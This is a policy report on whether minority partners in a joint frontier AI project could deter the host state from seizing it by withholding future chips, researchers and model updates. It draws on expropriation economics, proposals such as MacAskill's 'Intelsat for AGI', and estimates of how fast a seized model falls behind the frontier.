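# Continuing dependence on chips, researchers and updates as a check on host seizure of joint AI projects

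## Joint AI projects and the risk of seizure by the host

In a joint frontier AI project, several states would pool money, computer chips and people to build frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable in existence at a given time. No group of states runs such a project yet. Several researchers have drawn up plans for one, some because they fear that a single country will end up controlling the technology, others because they want one supervised developer instead of a race among many. The host is the state whose territory holds most of the project's data centres and staff. A minority partner is a member state that has less than half of the votes or equity and does not control the site.

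A joint AI project is vulnerable to seizure because the host can send police or soldiers into the building and its partners cannot. Seizure means the host takes sole control of the project's facilities, staff or models against the partners' will.

One reason a host might not seize a joint AI project is that such a project is never finished. Chips fail and fall behind newer ones, researchers leave, and a model that leads the field one year may trail it the next. If the partners supply some of what keeps the project going, they can stop, and the loss this would cause the host gives them leverage. The claim that this leverage would restrain the host can be called the dependence argument. It is appealing because nobody would have to enforce anything on the host's soil.

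### What the project consists of

A training run is the large computation that produces a new AI model or substantially improves one. It uses AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The amount of calculation available is called compute, and engineers measure what a run uses in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times its predecessor GPT-2, and thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. He estimated that a run on that scale would need tens of millions of chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's leading accelerator when he wrote), 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Few governments would pay for that alone, which is one reason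 to develop AI jointly.

A training run produces weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can use the model without asking the people who made it. The remaining component is those people, the researchers who design the runs and the engineers who keep the machines working. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work or working beside experts and which documents do not fully convey.

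Belfield makes two observations that bear on the partners' leverage. Frontier AI needs "a regular supply of state-of-the-art chips", so a single large delivery is not enough. Many steps in the chip supply chain also have only one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Both observations rest on Belfield's stated assumption that progress will continue to depend mainly on more compute. Better training methods could weaken that dependence. A host that is short of chips but good at methods can still increase its effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on it.

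### Why one member ends up as host

The host need not be a powerful member. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, in a neutral place such as Singapore, which they picked for its expertise, its stability and its good relations with both the US and China. Such a host would probably have to import nearly all of its accelerators and much of its talent, so the dependence argument is easier to make for it than for a host that already leads the field.

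Belfield's joint project is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. From here on, this report uses William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* as its main example. MacAskill is a philosopher, and the research organisation Forethought published his note in January 2026 as work in progress. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who now do them. He calls his scheme "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation of the 1960s.

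The project has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because chipmaking depends on them, which Forethought says gives them "hard power when it comes to AI development". Taiwan, home of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, is left out of the founders to make China more likely to join later.

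Votes are proportional to equity. The US gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, countries in good standing get 10%, and later entrants can buy the remaining 23%. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the US can decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

MacAskill's proposal would put half of the compute in the US and half in the other founding countries. He argues that the US is more likely to join a project that it hosts, that its electricity generally costs less, and that it can expand its power supply more easily than many of the others. The US would in practice be the host, even with only half of the compute, because the other half could be spread over as many as eight countries. Much of the staff would also work in the US, since the companies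 he names as possible contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are American or American-owned. More generally, the strongest member of a joint project can most easily stay out and build alone, so letting it host is part of what persuades it to join.

Members also promise to stop frontier training outside the project. A partner that keeps this promise has no frontier project of its own to fall back on if the host defects, so its leverage would come largely from what it can withhold.

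MacAskill worries about defection, such as the US taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. As safeguards, he proposes giving the founders kill switches and dividing the encrypted weights among them. But he concedes, in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, that the US plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the switches.

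The satellite precedent is somewhat more encouraging. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, recount how the US entered Intelsat in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Under the definitive agreements of 1973, it accepted a cap of 40% and the American company Comsat lost the management of the system, so a dominant member gave up power roughly as agreed. However, a satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so the US needed other countries' consent for as long as it wanted a global network. A data centre full of accelerators can keep running without foreign partners, for whoever holds the building and the power supply. MacAskill and Hadshar say the US depends more heavily on its allies to develop AGI than it did for satellites, but the dependence argument holds only if that remains true after the project has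 been built.

### Threats made before the bargain and after it

Forethought lists threats the other countries could make. They could refuse to supply the US with GPUs, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, or other essential chipmaking equipment. They could supply China instead, or forbid their citizens to work on AI projects based in the US. Further down, the list includes closing their markets to AI products, building a rival project, and even launching cyber attacks or strikes on data centres.

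The note presents all of these as ways to pressure the US into joining. It does not argue for using them years later to deter a seizure. To guard against defection, it relies on the kill switches and the divided weights.

A threat that is only partly credible may persuade the US to share an AI project but fail to stop it from seizing the project later. MacAskill remarks that the threats made at the founding might not need to be particularly credible, since the US is being asked for so little and would still control the vast majority of what happens. Deterring a seizure is a larger request, because it means asking a government that has the most powerful technology in the world inside its borders to leave it in shared hands. Before the founding, the partners are also withholding things that the US does not yet have. Ten years later, the accelerators are already installed in the US, and American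 engineers have spent those years working beside Dutch and Korean ones.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard's research project on multinational companies, called this loss of position the obsolescing bargain in his book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). In his account, host governments ask investors after entry, "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it happens. A company planning a mine can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the mine offers good terms. Once the company has invested, it cannot move the mine, and this gives the government leverage. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business and the government needs the foreign company less. If profits turn out higher than anyone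 expected, the original terms start to look like a bad deal for the country. The government raises taxes, adds conditions and, in the extreme case, expropriates the mine.

The minority partners' position is close to that of the company in Vernon's account, with the data centre in place of the mine. The local learning corresponds to absorption, in which host-country staff pick up the partners' know-how during joint work. The partners are worse off than Vernon's companies in one respect, because his typical host was a developing country with much to learn, whereas the US would start near the top in expertise.

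The theory's mixed record helps the dependence argument. The theory fits the mines and oil fields that governments nationalised in the 1970s well, but it fits factories much less well. Eden and colleagues report that companies with factories mostly kept their bargaining power. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, found that companies lose bargaining power very slowly where technology keeps changing. A company that can offer "a stream of new investments" keeps the government dependent on it for the next product or process. In the Mexican car industry, the government was strongest when foreign manufacturers wanted to get in. Afterwards, the promise of further technology helped to keep it dependent on them.

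Chile's nationalisation of copper shows that a company's preparation can greatly raise the price a host pays for seizing its assets without preventing the seizure. In 1971 the Chilean government nationalised the mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country beforehand, and though it still lost its mine, it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

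### Stock and flow

The copper mine and the car factory differ in how much of their value is already there when the government seizes them. That value is the stock, and what must keep arriving afterwards is the flow. In a joint AI project, the stock is the buildings and their power supply, the installed accelerators, the model weights, and the staff who stay and what they have learned. The flow is newer accelerators, spare parts, new recruits, and the improvements in method that the partners' researchers would have brought.

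Partners can withhold only future chips, researchers and updates. The host keeps the knowledge and chips it has seized, and can start training new models with them immediately. Withholding can make each later training run smaller or less well executed than it would have been, while developers elsewhere move ahead. Some of those developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and each release reduces the seized project's advantage. The decay rate is the annual rate at which the seized project loses value after the partners' inputs stop. The lower this rate, the longer the host benefits from the seizure.

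Economists have formalised the host's choice, among them Thomas and Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, as a short-term gain from taking the investment set against the long-term value of good relations with the investor. For a joint AI project, the long-term side outweighs the short-term one only if four premises hold:

1. A seized project loses value, and loses it fast, unless new inputs keep arriving.
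2. The host cannot replace the partners' inputs, from its own resources or from other suppliers, before the loss hurts.
3. The partners control those inputs and would withhold them, at a cost to themselves and in the face of whatever the host threatens in return.
4. The host cares more about the capability it will have in later years than about what it holds on the day of the seizure.

The argument needs all four premises to hold at once, and their strength can change over time. Host-country staff learn more with each year of joint work, so the second premise is likely to be weaker in the project's tenth year than in its first, at least for know-how. The third premise fits poorly with MacAskill's own membership list, because the manufacturer of the most important chips is in Taiwan, which is not a founder and may have strong reasons of its own to stay on good terms with Washington. The cut-off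 also deters seizure only if the host expects it before acting.

The fourth premise depends on what the host wants, which can't be determined by counting its chips. Forethought considers a scenario in which political leaders believe that an intelligence explosion is near, meaning a period in which AI systems speed up AI research itself, with training methods improving perhaps a hundred-thousandfold within a year. MacAskill expects the partners' more extreme threats to become plausible in that scenario, because they would fear losing everything. But the host might also need its partners least then. A government that thinks the installed chips and current weights can put it beyond everyone's reach in twelve months will not worry much about deliveries in year three. In the notes to Forethought's newsletter edition, MacAskill writes that he now puts more weight on a software-only explosion, one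 driven by better methods without more chips, being "relatively muted". That would strengthen the dependence argument, but he gives it as a reason for having become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

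## Economic models of when seizure pays

Since at least the early 1980s, economists have modelled a problem much like the host's, in which a government has foreign-owned assets on its territory, no court can stop it from taking them, and the owners can respond only by withdrawing their help. These models can help work out how patient a host must be, and how quickly a seized project must lose value, for the dependence argument to hold. They cannot show whether the US would seize a joint AI project.

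### Capital stays and managers leave

Eaton and Gersovitz (1982), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility*, start with an economy that makes a single product, with output F(K, H, L). K is capital, meaning the plant, equipment and stocks that remain in the country after a seizure. H is managerial services, broadly defined to include technical knowledge, organisational ability and access to foreign markets. L is local labour. Capital and managers can both come from abroad, but the government can seize only the capital, because the foreign managers go home.

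In a joint AI project, K would be the data centres, the installed chips and the weights stored on them, and H would be the work of the partners' researchers. Chips the partners have not yet delivered belong with H, since they too stop coming after a seizure.

The host compares two incomes. Under cooperation it receives Y, which is what remains of the output after the foreign owners and managers have taken their part. After a seizure it keeps the whole output, but has to produce it with its own managers alone. If H₀ stands for these home-grown managers, the host seizes when

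F(K, H₀, L) > Y

If production requires managers and the host has none, a seized plant makes nothing, so no amount of foreign capital is worth taking. If the host already has all the managers it needs, it loses nothing when the foreigners leave and would seize any amount, so investors who foresee this stay away. Between these extremes, investors bring in capital only up to the point where seizure would become profitable. No seizures occur in this version of the model, yet the host gets less investment than it would if it could commit not to seize. A long period without seizures can therefore mean that the partners kept the most valuable assets out of reach.

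Eaton and Gersovitz also model the problem of absorption, showing that seizure becomes more attractive when the host has more home-grown managers. Under cooperation, an additional local manager just replaces a foreigner on the same salary. After a seizure managers are scarce, so the same person adds much more. As seizure becomes more attractive, foreign investment falls, and the host's national income can fall too.

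The same assumptions imply a rule of thumb that Eaton and Gersovitz do not state. Each additional manager adds less output than the one before, so a project that keeps a given fraction of its managers keeps at least that fraction of its output. In this one-period model, a host therefore always gains by seizing the project if it supplies a larger fraction of the skilled people than its share of the proceeds. Forethought's proposal gives the US 52% of the equity, so the US would gain by seizing the project if the people who would stay on afterwards held more than 52% of its skill. The actual threshold could be much lower. It is 27% if output rises with the square root of H, a common textbook assumption.

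That weakens the dependence argument, because many of the staff would probably be American. But the rule treats skilled people as interchangeable, and a few foreign specialists may do work that nobody else in the project can. The one-period model also leaves out what the host loses in later years.

### Why the partners would carry out the threat

After a seizure, some foreign managers might do better to accept a good salary from the new owner. Eaton and Gersovitz assume the investors withdraw them anyway, to protect a reputation for punishing governments that seize. Without such a reputation, they write, investors "have no incentive, ex post, to impose a penalty". Hosts would then always seize, and nobody would invest abroad.

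A mining company has good reason to care about its reputation because it deals with many governments over decades. The members of a joint AI project may face only one seizure, so punishing it would do less to protect them in future. They would need another motive to punish the host, such as fear of what it would do with the project.

The model also allows for a general penalty P, such as a trade embargo, which reduces the host's income after a seizure to F(K, H₀, L) − P. When many investors compete, a larger penalty makes the host better off because they are willing to bring in more capital. With a single investor, a larger penalty makes the host worse off because the investor can deter seizure with a smaller payment. Partners who negotiate with the US as one bloc would resemble the single investor, which gives the US a reason to resist strong penalties when the project begins.

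Partners who cut off everything at the first violation would have nothing left to deter the next one. Thomas and Worrall describe the Hickenlooper Amendment, a US law of the 1960s that required the president to suspend aid to governments that took American property and did not honour their obligations within six months. The US invoked it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American companies. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all its other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid.

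Investors can also make the assets themselves less useful to a government that takes them. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a company may pay more for an inflexible technology that works badly without its own managers. MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights would serve the same purpose. They reduce what the host can do with K, whereas withholding chips and researchers reduces H.

### Future investment as the hostage

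Thomas and Worrall find the timing in Eaton and Gersovitz's model "rather forced", because the host decides whether to seize before the company commits its managers. In their own model the two sides meet again every year, without end. The company invests, luck determines how much the investment produces, and the government either gives the company its agreed part or keeps everything. If it keeps everything, the company never invests there again. The government honours the agreement as long as

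this year's payment + discounted value of all later payments ≥ this year's whole output

The company's best plan is to start small. Investment then rises or stays level, and a host that does not mind risk receives nothing until investment is close to its highest level. The company delays these payments so that the host has something to lose by seizing the project, and as the payments get closer, the company can safely invest more. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies split investments into stages, against their engineers' advice, so that they would have something new to offer when governments pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages.

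A joint AI project that followed this pattern would begin with modest facilities on the host's soil and promise the host larger returns later. MacAskill's plan does sell some equity in stages, to finance successive training runs. But it gives the US its 52% from the outset, and MacAskill wants runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, ideally starting fairly soon. That schedule leaves little time to build up future returns that the host would lose by seizing the project.

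Two assumptions in the basic model favour the investor. The first is that capital wears out completely within a year, so a host that seizes the project gets little beyond that year's output. The second is that the host cannot run the project by itself. Thomas and Worrall extend the model to capital that lasts. Investment still builds up gradually, but a host that seizes the project gets a working plant as well as the year's output.

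The assumption that the relationship has no end matters even more for AI. If both sides knew which year would be the last, the government would seize in that year. The company would foresee this and refuse to invest in it, so the government would have no reason to hold off in the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year. An AI system that could replace the partners' researchers and help the host make its own chips would create such an end, because the host would no longer need its partners. Nobody knows in advance when this would happen, so cooperation need not fail from the start. But each year there is some chance that the partners' inputs are about to become worthless, and a host that expects this will discount the future more heavily.

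Cutting the host off also costs the company its future profits, so both sides would gain from a new deal after a seizure. Thomas and Worrall therefore model a case where the only believable punishment is a return to the terms that are worst for the host but still best for the company. In their simplest example, the company can invest the efficient amount if the host values next year's income at half of this year's or more. If renegotiation is possible, the host has to value it at about 71% or more, because a host that expects forgiveness must be more patient for the threat to restrain it.

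### A technology lead as a property right

Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, drops the assumption that the government cannot run the project. In his model, the government can run it but earns only a fraction of the company's profit, and foreign investment is possible only while that fraction is low enough. In the published version, Opp (2012) writes that the firm's technology edge "generates endogenous property rights", meaning that the company keeps its property because the government would run it badly, even though no court would protect it.

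Opp gives the example of Bolivia, whose government announced that it would take over the gas sector but had to abandon the plan in 2006 for lack of local expertise. He also cites a study that found national oil companies to be up to 50% less productive than private ones, with Venezuela's the furthest behind.

Greater skill benefits the government only up to a point. At low levels of skill, improvement lets it demand a larger share of the profit. Beyond a certain level, the government is so tempted to seize that the company invests less, and eventually nothing. An AI host near the top of the field may already be past that level. If so, the partners would be unwise to build there without some other safeguard.

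In Opp's model, a government that suddenly becomes less patient, after a change of regime or a shortage of cash, first seizes the sectors where the companies' lead is smallest. Opp finds support in Kobrin's count of expropriations in the 1960s and 1970s, in which mines and utilities were at greater risk than manufacturers. A host could treat a joint AI project the same way, taking over the data centres it can run while still buying the chips it cannot make. Opp's remedy is for companies in different sectors to punish a seizure together. Among the partners in an AI project, a Dutch or Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment would then have to stop deliveries because of a seizure that had not affected its own business.

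### What ownership shares can show

Kobrin's study of 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturing firms in 49 developing countries is the main statistical support for the dependence argument. Kobrin found that changing technology protects a company's bargaining power. Power could still shift to the host where technology was mature and the subsidiary did not depend much on the firm's global network. The company's relative power could increase where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries.

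Kobrin measured bargaining success mainly by how much of the subsidiary the American parent owned. He discusses a weakness of this measure in his notes, which is that it ignores what each side wanted. Suppose that a parent owns 60%. If it wanted 100% and the government wanted it to have 50%, the government did well. If it wanted 66% and the government wanted it to have 40%, the company did well. Kobrin's notes give a formula by Donald Lecraw that divides the distance between the actual share and the government's goal by the distance between the company's goal and the actual share. The first company scores 0.25 and the second 3.3. Kobrin had too few subsidiaries per firm, and too few investors per country, to correct his own data in this way.

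Using ownership shares to study seizure raises a larger problem, because they reflect the terms between two parties that still deal with each other. A company can own all of a factory until the day a government seizes it. A subsidiary that a government had already taken would not normally appear in such data as a foreign subsidiary. Kobrin also removed eleven firms that reported no longer manufacturing in developing countries, whatever their reasons for leaving. His results are good evidence that companies with new technology got better terms, but weaker evidence that governments never found it worthwhile to expel them.

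The manufacturers Kobrin describes also kept their laboratories at home. According to figures he cites, American parent companies spent $37.6 billion on research and development in the US in 1982, while their subsidiaries in developing countries spent $260 million, less than 1% as much. A host could therefore learn to run a factory without learning to design the next one. A joint AI project would do much of its research in the host country, so the other partners could not count on the same protection.

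Thomas and Worrall are more pessimistic about manufacturing. In their model, the company's expected future returns decline over time even if it keeps investing. They see this as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain and argue that any opposing forces would have to be especially strong. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because in the model the host leaves the company in place in return for a growing income. Partners in a joint AI project might have to accept the same trade, conceding a little more each year to a host they cannot risk provoking.

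### A break-even rate of decay

A small calculation, which is this report's own illustration, shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that a joint AI project produces the same value every year as long as all the partners cooperate. The host receives a share s of it. If the host seizes the project, it receives everything, but the value then falls at the decay rate δ. The host discounts the future at a rate r per year. Measured in years of the project's full value, and with compounding at every moment, the two options are worth:

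- cooperation: s / r
- seizure: 1 / (r + δ)

Cooperation is worth more to the host when

δ > r(1 − s) / s

The US would hold 52% under MacAskill's proposal. A patient host with that share and r = 0.10 values a benefit one year away at about 90% of the same benefit today. The break-even decay rate is then about 0.09 a year, which would halve the seized project's value in 7.5 years. A frontier model that nobody updated would very likely lose value faster than that, but a seized project that goes on training is harder to judge (the next section covers the measurements). At r = 1.0, the host values a benefit one year away at only 37% of the same benefit today. The break-even rate rises to about 0.92 a year, so the project's value would have to halve in nine months.

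A smaller share also raises the threshold, because the host has more to gain by taking the rest. For a small neutral host with 20% of the benefits and r = 0.10, the threshold is a decay rate of 0.40. But such a host relies more heavily on imported chips and staff, so its seized project should decay faster.

The host may also gain something at once, for example by putting copied weights to an urgent military use that its partners had vetoed. Let G be this one-off gain, again in years of the project's full value. Cooperation is now worth more only if

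s / r > G + 1 / (r + δ)

| Host's share (s) | Discount rate (r) | One-off gain (G) | Decay rate needed | Value must halve in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.10 | none | 0.09 | 7.5 years |
| 0.52 | 0.10 | 1 year | 0.14 | 5 years |
| 0.52 | 0.10 | 3 years | 0.35 | 2 years |
| 0.52 | 1.0 | none | 0.92 | 9 months |
| 0.52 | 1.0 | 3 months | 2.7 | 3 months |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | none | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
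| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 year | 0.90 | 9 months |

If G reaches s / r, no rate of decay is fast enough to deter seizure, because the gain on the first day is worth at least as much as everything the host would get from cooperating. That threshold is 5.2 years of the project's output for the patient host with 52%, and about six months' output for the impatient one.

An immediate penalty from the partners works like a negative G. If a seized project did not decay at all, the partners would have to inflict a loss worth 4.8 years of output to deter the patient host, but only about half a year's worth to deter the impatient one. Withholding future chips is a weak threat against a government that wants results this year, and an immediate trade embargo might work better.

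The formula also assumes that the partners are certain to cut the host off. Suppose they do so only with probability q, and otherwise keep supplying it as if nothing had happened. With no one-off gain, cooperation is then worth more when

q × δ / (r + δ) > 1 − s

At s = 0.52, q has to exceed 48% to deter seizure, even if the project would collapse as soon as supplies stopped. With a decay rate of 0.40 and r = 0.10, it has to exceed 60%. The partners' willingness to cut off supplies can therefore matter as much as the project's technical dependence on those supplies.

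Two changes to the assumptions favour the partners. First, if the shared project would grow in value by about 5% a year but a seized one would stand still, a patient host with a 52% share would lose by seizing it. Second, MacAskill would put only half of the compute in the US, so if value were proportional to compute, the US would lose by seizing even without any decay, exchanging 52% of the benefits for 50%. Value probably isn't proportional to compute, since one copy of the weights may be enough to run the best model anywhere. Still, spreading out the data centres reduces what the host would gain on the first day, which withholding supplies cannot do.

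### Whose discount rate

A leader who expects to leave office soon may care little about what a seized project is worth in five years. In *Democracy and Expropriations*, Christensen (2010) models a president who decides before an election whether to seize a project. Up to a point, stronger competition for power makes seizure more likely, because a successor may have to bear the consequences. Beyond that point, voters respond to the president's conduct strongly enough to restrain it. Legislatures and courts that can overturn a seizure also reduce the risk. Christensen found broad support for this in data on seven mineral sectors in 27 developing countries from 1960 to 2002.

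If a leader cares nothing for what happens after leaving office, the yearly chance of losing office is added to r in the inequality. A president with a 10% discount rate and a 25% yearly chance of leaving office would act as if r were 0.35. The seized project would then have to lose half its value in about two years, instead of 7.5. Mining policy in developing countries is only a rough guide to the US, where institutions could block a seizure, though presidents also face term limits.

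Opp says a shortage of cash can trigger a seizure. *Crisis and contract breach* (Jensen, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that governments are less likely to expropriate during an economic crisis, so hard times do not necessarily make them less patient.

Leaders may also seize foreign assets when doing so hurts their country. Johnston, Janz and Mahdavi (2015) argue that such seizures do not typically benefit the public, although governments often claim a public purpose. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that a government may care more about some groups than about national income. In one version of their model, domestic managers gain from a seizure because their skills become scarce, while workers and owners of capital can lose. The host's own AI researchers might gain in the same way as the managers.

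The dependence argument faces a more basic challenge from the historical record. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, found that just 28 governments carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation in developing countries between 1960 and 1985. He concluded that these governments were mostly reacting against dependence on foreigners, often with colonial roots. Dependence was therefore part of the motive for seizure, whereas the models treat it as a deterrent. The US has no comparable history with the Netherlands or Japan. But a government that came to find foreign votes over its most powerful technology intolerable would count ending them as a gain, which would belong in G.

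A host can also reduce its dependence before it seizes anything. In *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change*, Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025) model industries in which political shocks could disrupt the supply of foreign inputs. They predict that greater exposure leads to more innovation at home and, in time, less reliance on those inputs. If a partner reminds the host too often of what it could withhold, the host may develop a substitute, and δ would then be lower by the time the host considered seizure.

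## How fast a seized system falls behind without new training runs

The weights of a trained model do not wear out. If a host seized a frontier system and never trained again, the system would be just as capable five years later, provided the chips kept running, but it would rank lower against other models. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of its flagship, in August 2025. *GPT-5 mini*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks the model 5th of 136 at its release and joint 91st of 242 now.

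The first premise of the dependence argument, that a seized project loses value fast, is therefore mostly a claim about its rank against other projects. It also depends on whether the host keeps training. A host that only runs the seized model falls behind as fast as the frontier advances, but further training with the chips and people it has slows this.

### What updates supply

The largest update is a new base model. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, then train it further to reason, follow instructions and use tools. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the company's internal measurements of its base models' log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for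 GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, these figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 45%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared over those seemingly small steps, and that it was not clear beforehand that they would. OpenAI had given its models open maths problems for over a year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, they began answering long-standing questions one after another once the company moved to a model scoring about 0.76. A host without new base models might therefore fall behind in jumps, and it could not know in advance which abilities it would miss. The figures do not show how far OpenAI is ahead of anyone else. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's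 AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

Further training can achieve a lot without a larger base model. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains in mathematics and science had come largely without larger training runs. GPT-5 used less pretraining (the text-prediction stage) than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies lacked the computing power to scale up pretraining and run their experiments at the same time. This is encouraging for a host that is short of chips, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that scaling up the training that follows pretraining requires a lot of testing and high-quality data, which developers need time to design and collect. The host would inherit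 the existing data but would have to produce any new data itself.

Security fixes are a less visible kind of update. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general way round its refusals, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it has dealt with the problem. Engineers at a seized project could make such fixes too, but the partners' testers would no longer tell them about new weaknesses.

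Without new training runs, a seized model also gets no fresh data. It knows nothing about events, software or research that came after its training data, although users can give it recent documents to read. Using the model more may not help much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. Better serving software, which spreads users' requests across the chips, gets more work out of the same hardware. A host that cannot buy chips would miss those improvements most.

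### How fast the frontier moves

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* explains that the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks (standard tests) and needs at least four scores for each model. The scale is arbitrary, as Globaia notes, because Epoch assigned 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is informative only in comparison with others. Epoch also refits the index when it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

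Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that had topped the index on release since September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data by date instead and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The best score on the index is now 173, which is above the 170 that the trend reaches by the end of 2026 but still inside the trend's 90% interval.

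Leading AI models are usually overtaken within months. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

A rival would take longer than seven weeks to overtake a seized project, because that figure includes the many times companies overtook their own models. Ten of the 13 leading reasoning models in Epoch's analysis came from OpenAI. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5 in August 2025 and everyone else had carried on as they did, the first rival to pass it would have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, more than three months later. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5.2 Pro in December, no rival would have clearly passed it until Anthropic's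 Claude Opus 4.7 in April. A frontier model that is no longer updated therefore seems to keep its lead for three or four months when many companies are competing.

### An illustration of one year without new chips or methods

It is harder to estimate how fast a host that keeps training would fall behind, because nobody has cut off a leading AI developer in this way. As an illustration, suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and the efficiency of training methods grows threefold. The frontier's effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year.

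If the host starts level with the frontier and its partners withhold only chips, it still learns the new methods, so its effective compute triples in a year while the frontier's grows fifteenfold. The host then has one fifth of the frontier's effective compute after one year and 1/25 after two. If its partners withhold new methods as well, it has 1/15 after one year and 1/225 after two. In that case, if the host's own researchers doubled the efficiency of their methods each year while the frontier tripled its own, the host would have 2/15 after one year.

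These fractions overstate the loss of capability, because multiplying effective compute by a given factor tends to add a similar amount of capability each time rather than multiply it. If a fifteenfold increase produces a year of progress, a fivefold increase produces log 5 / log 15 of a year, or about seven months. On that assumption, a host without new chips falls about seven months further behind every year, and one without new chips or new methods falls twelve months further behind.

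Compute may be growing more slowly than fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in its headline figures for January 2026, puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. That covers all AI chips, including those that serve customers, not just those used for the largest training run. Belfield's projection of another ten-thousandfold increase by 2030 comes to about 3.7 times a year if it starts from GPT-4. Growth rates calculated from individual training runs vary widely with the choice of final model. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and only 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, calling the last two figures speculative. The table holds improvement in methods at threefold a year.

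| Yearly growth in compute | Basis | Share of the frontier's effective compute after a year without new chips | The same without new chips or methods | Time behind after a year without new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | the example | 1/5 | 1/15 | 7 months |
| 3.9x | GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 1/3.9 | 1/12 | 7 months |
| 3.3x | worldwide AI capacity | 1/3.3 | 1/10 | 6 months |
| 1.6x | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1/1.6 | 1/5 | 4 months |

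The threefold rate for methods is the less certain assumption. If methods improved tenfold a year, a host without new chips or methods would fall to 1/50 of the frontier level after a year. If they improved by only half, it would fall to 1/7.5. In the intelligence explosion that Forethought considers, methods would improve so fast that compute growth would hardly matter. The host's position would then depend heavily on whose AI systems were doing the research, and those systems might be its own.

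Chinese developers offer a rough check on the example, since US export controls limit their access to the best chips. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the US compute advantage at about tenfold and the resulting lead at about seven months. If so, a fivefold disadvantage would mean a lag of about five months, somewhat less than the seven in the example. The comparison is loose because Chinese companies can learn from American models and publications, while a host cut off from new methods could do so only in part.

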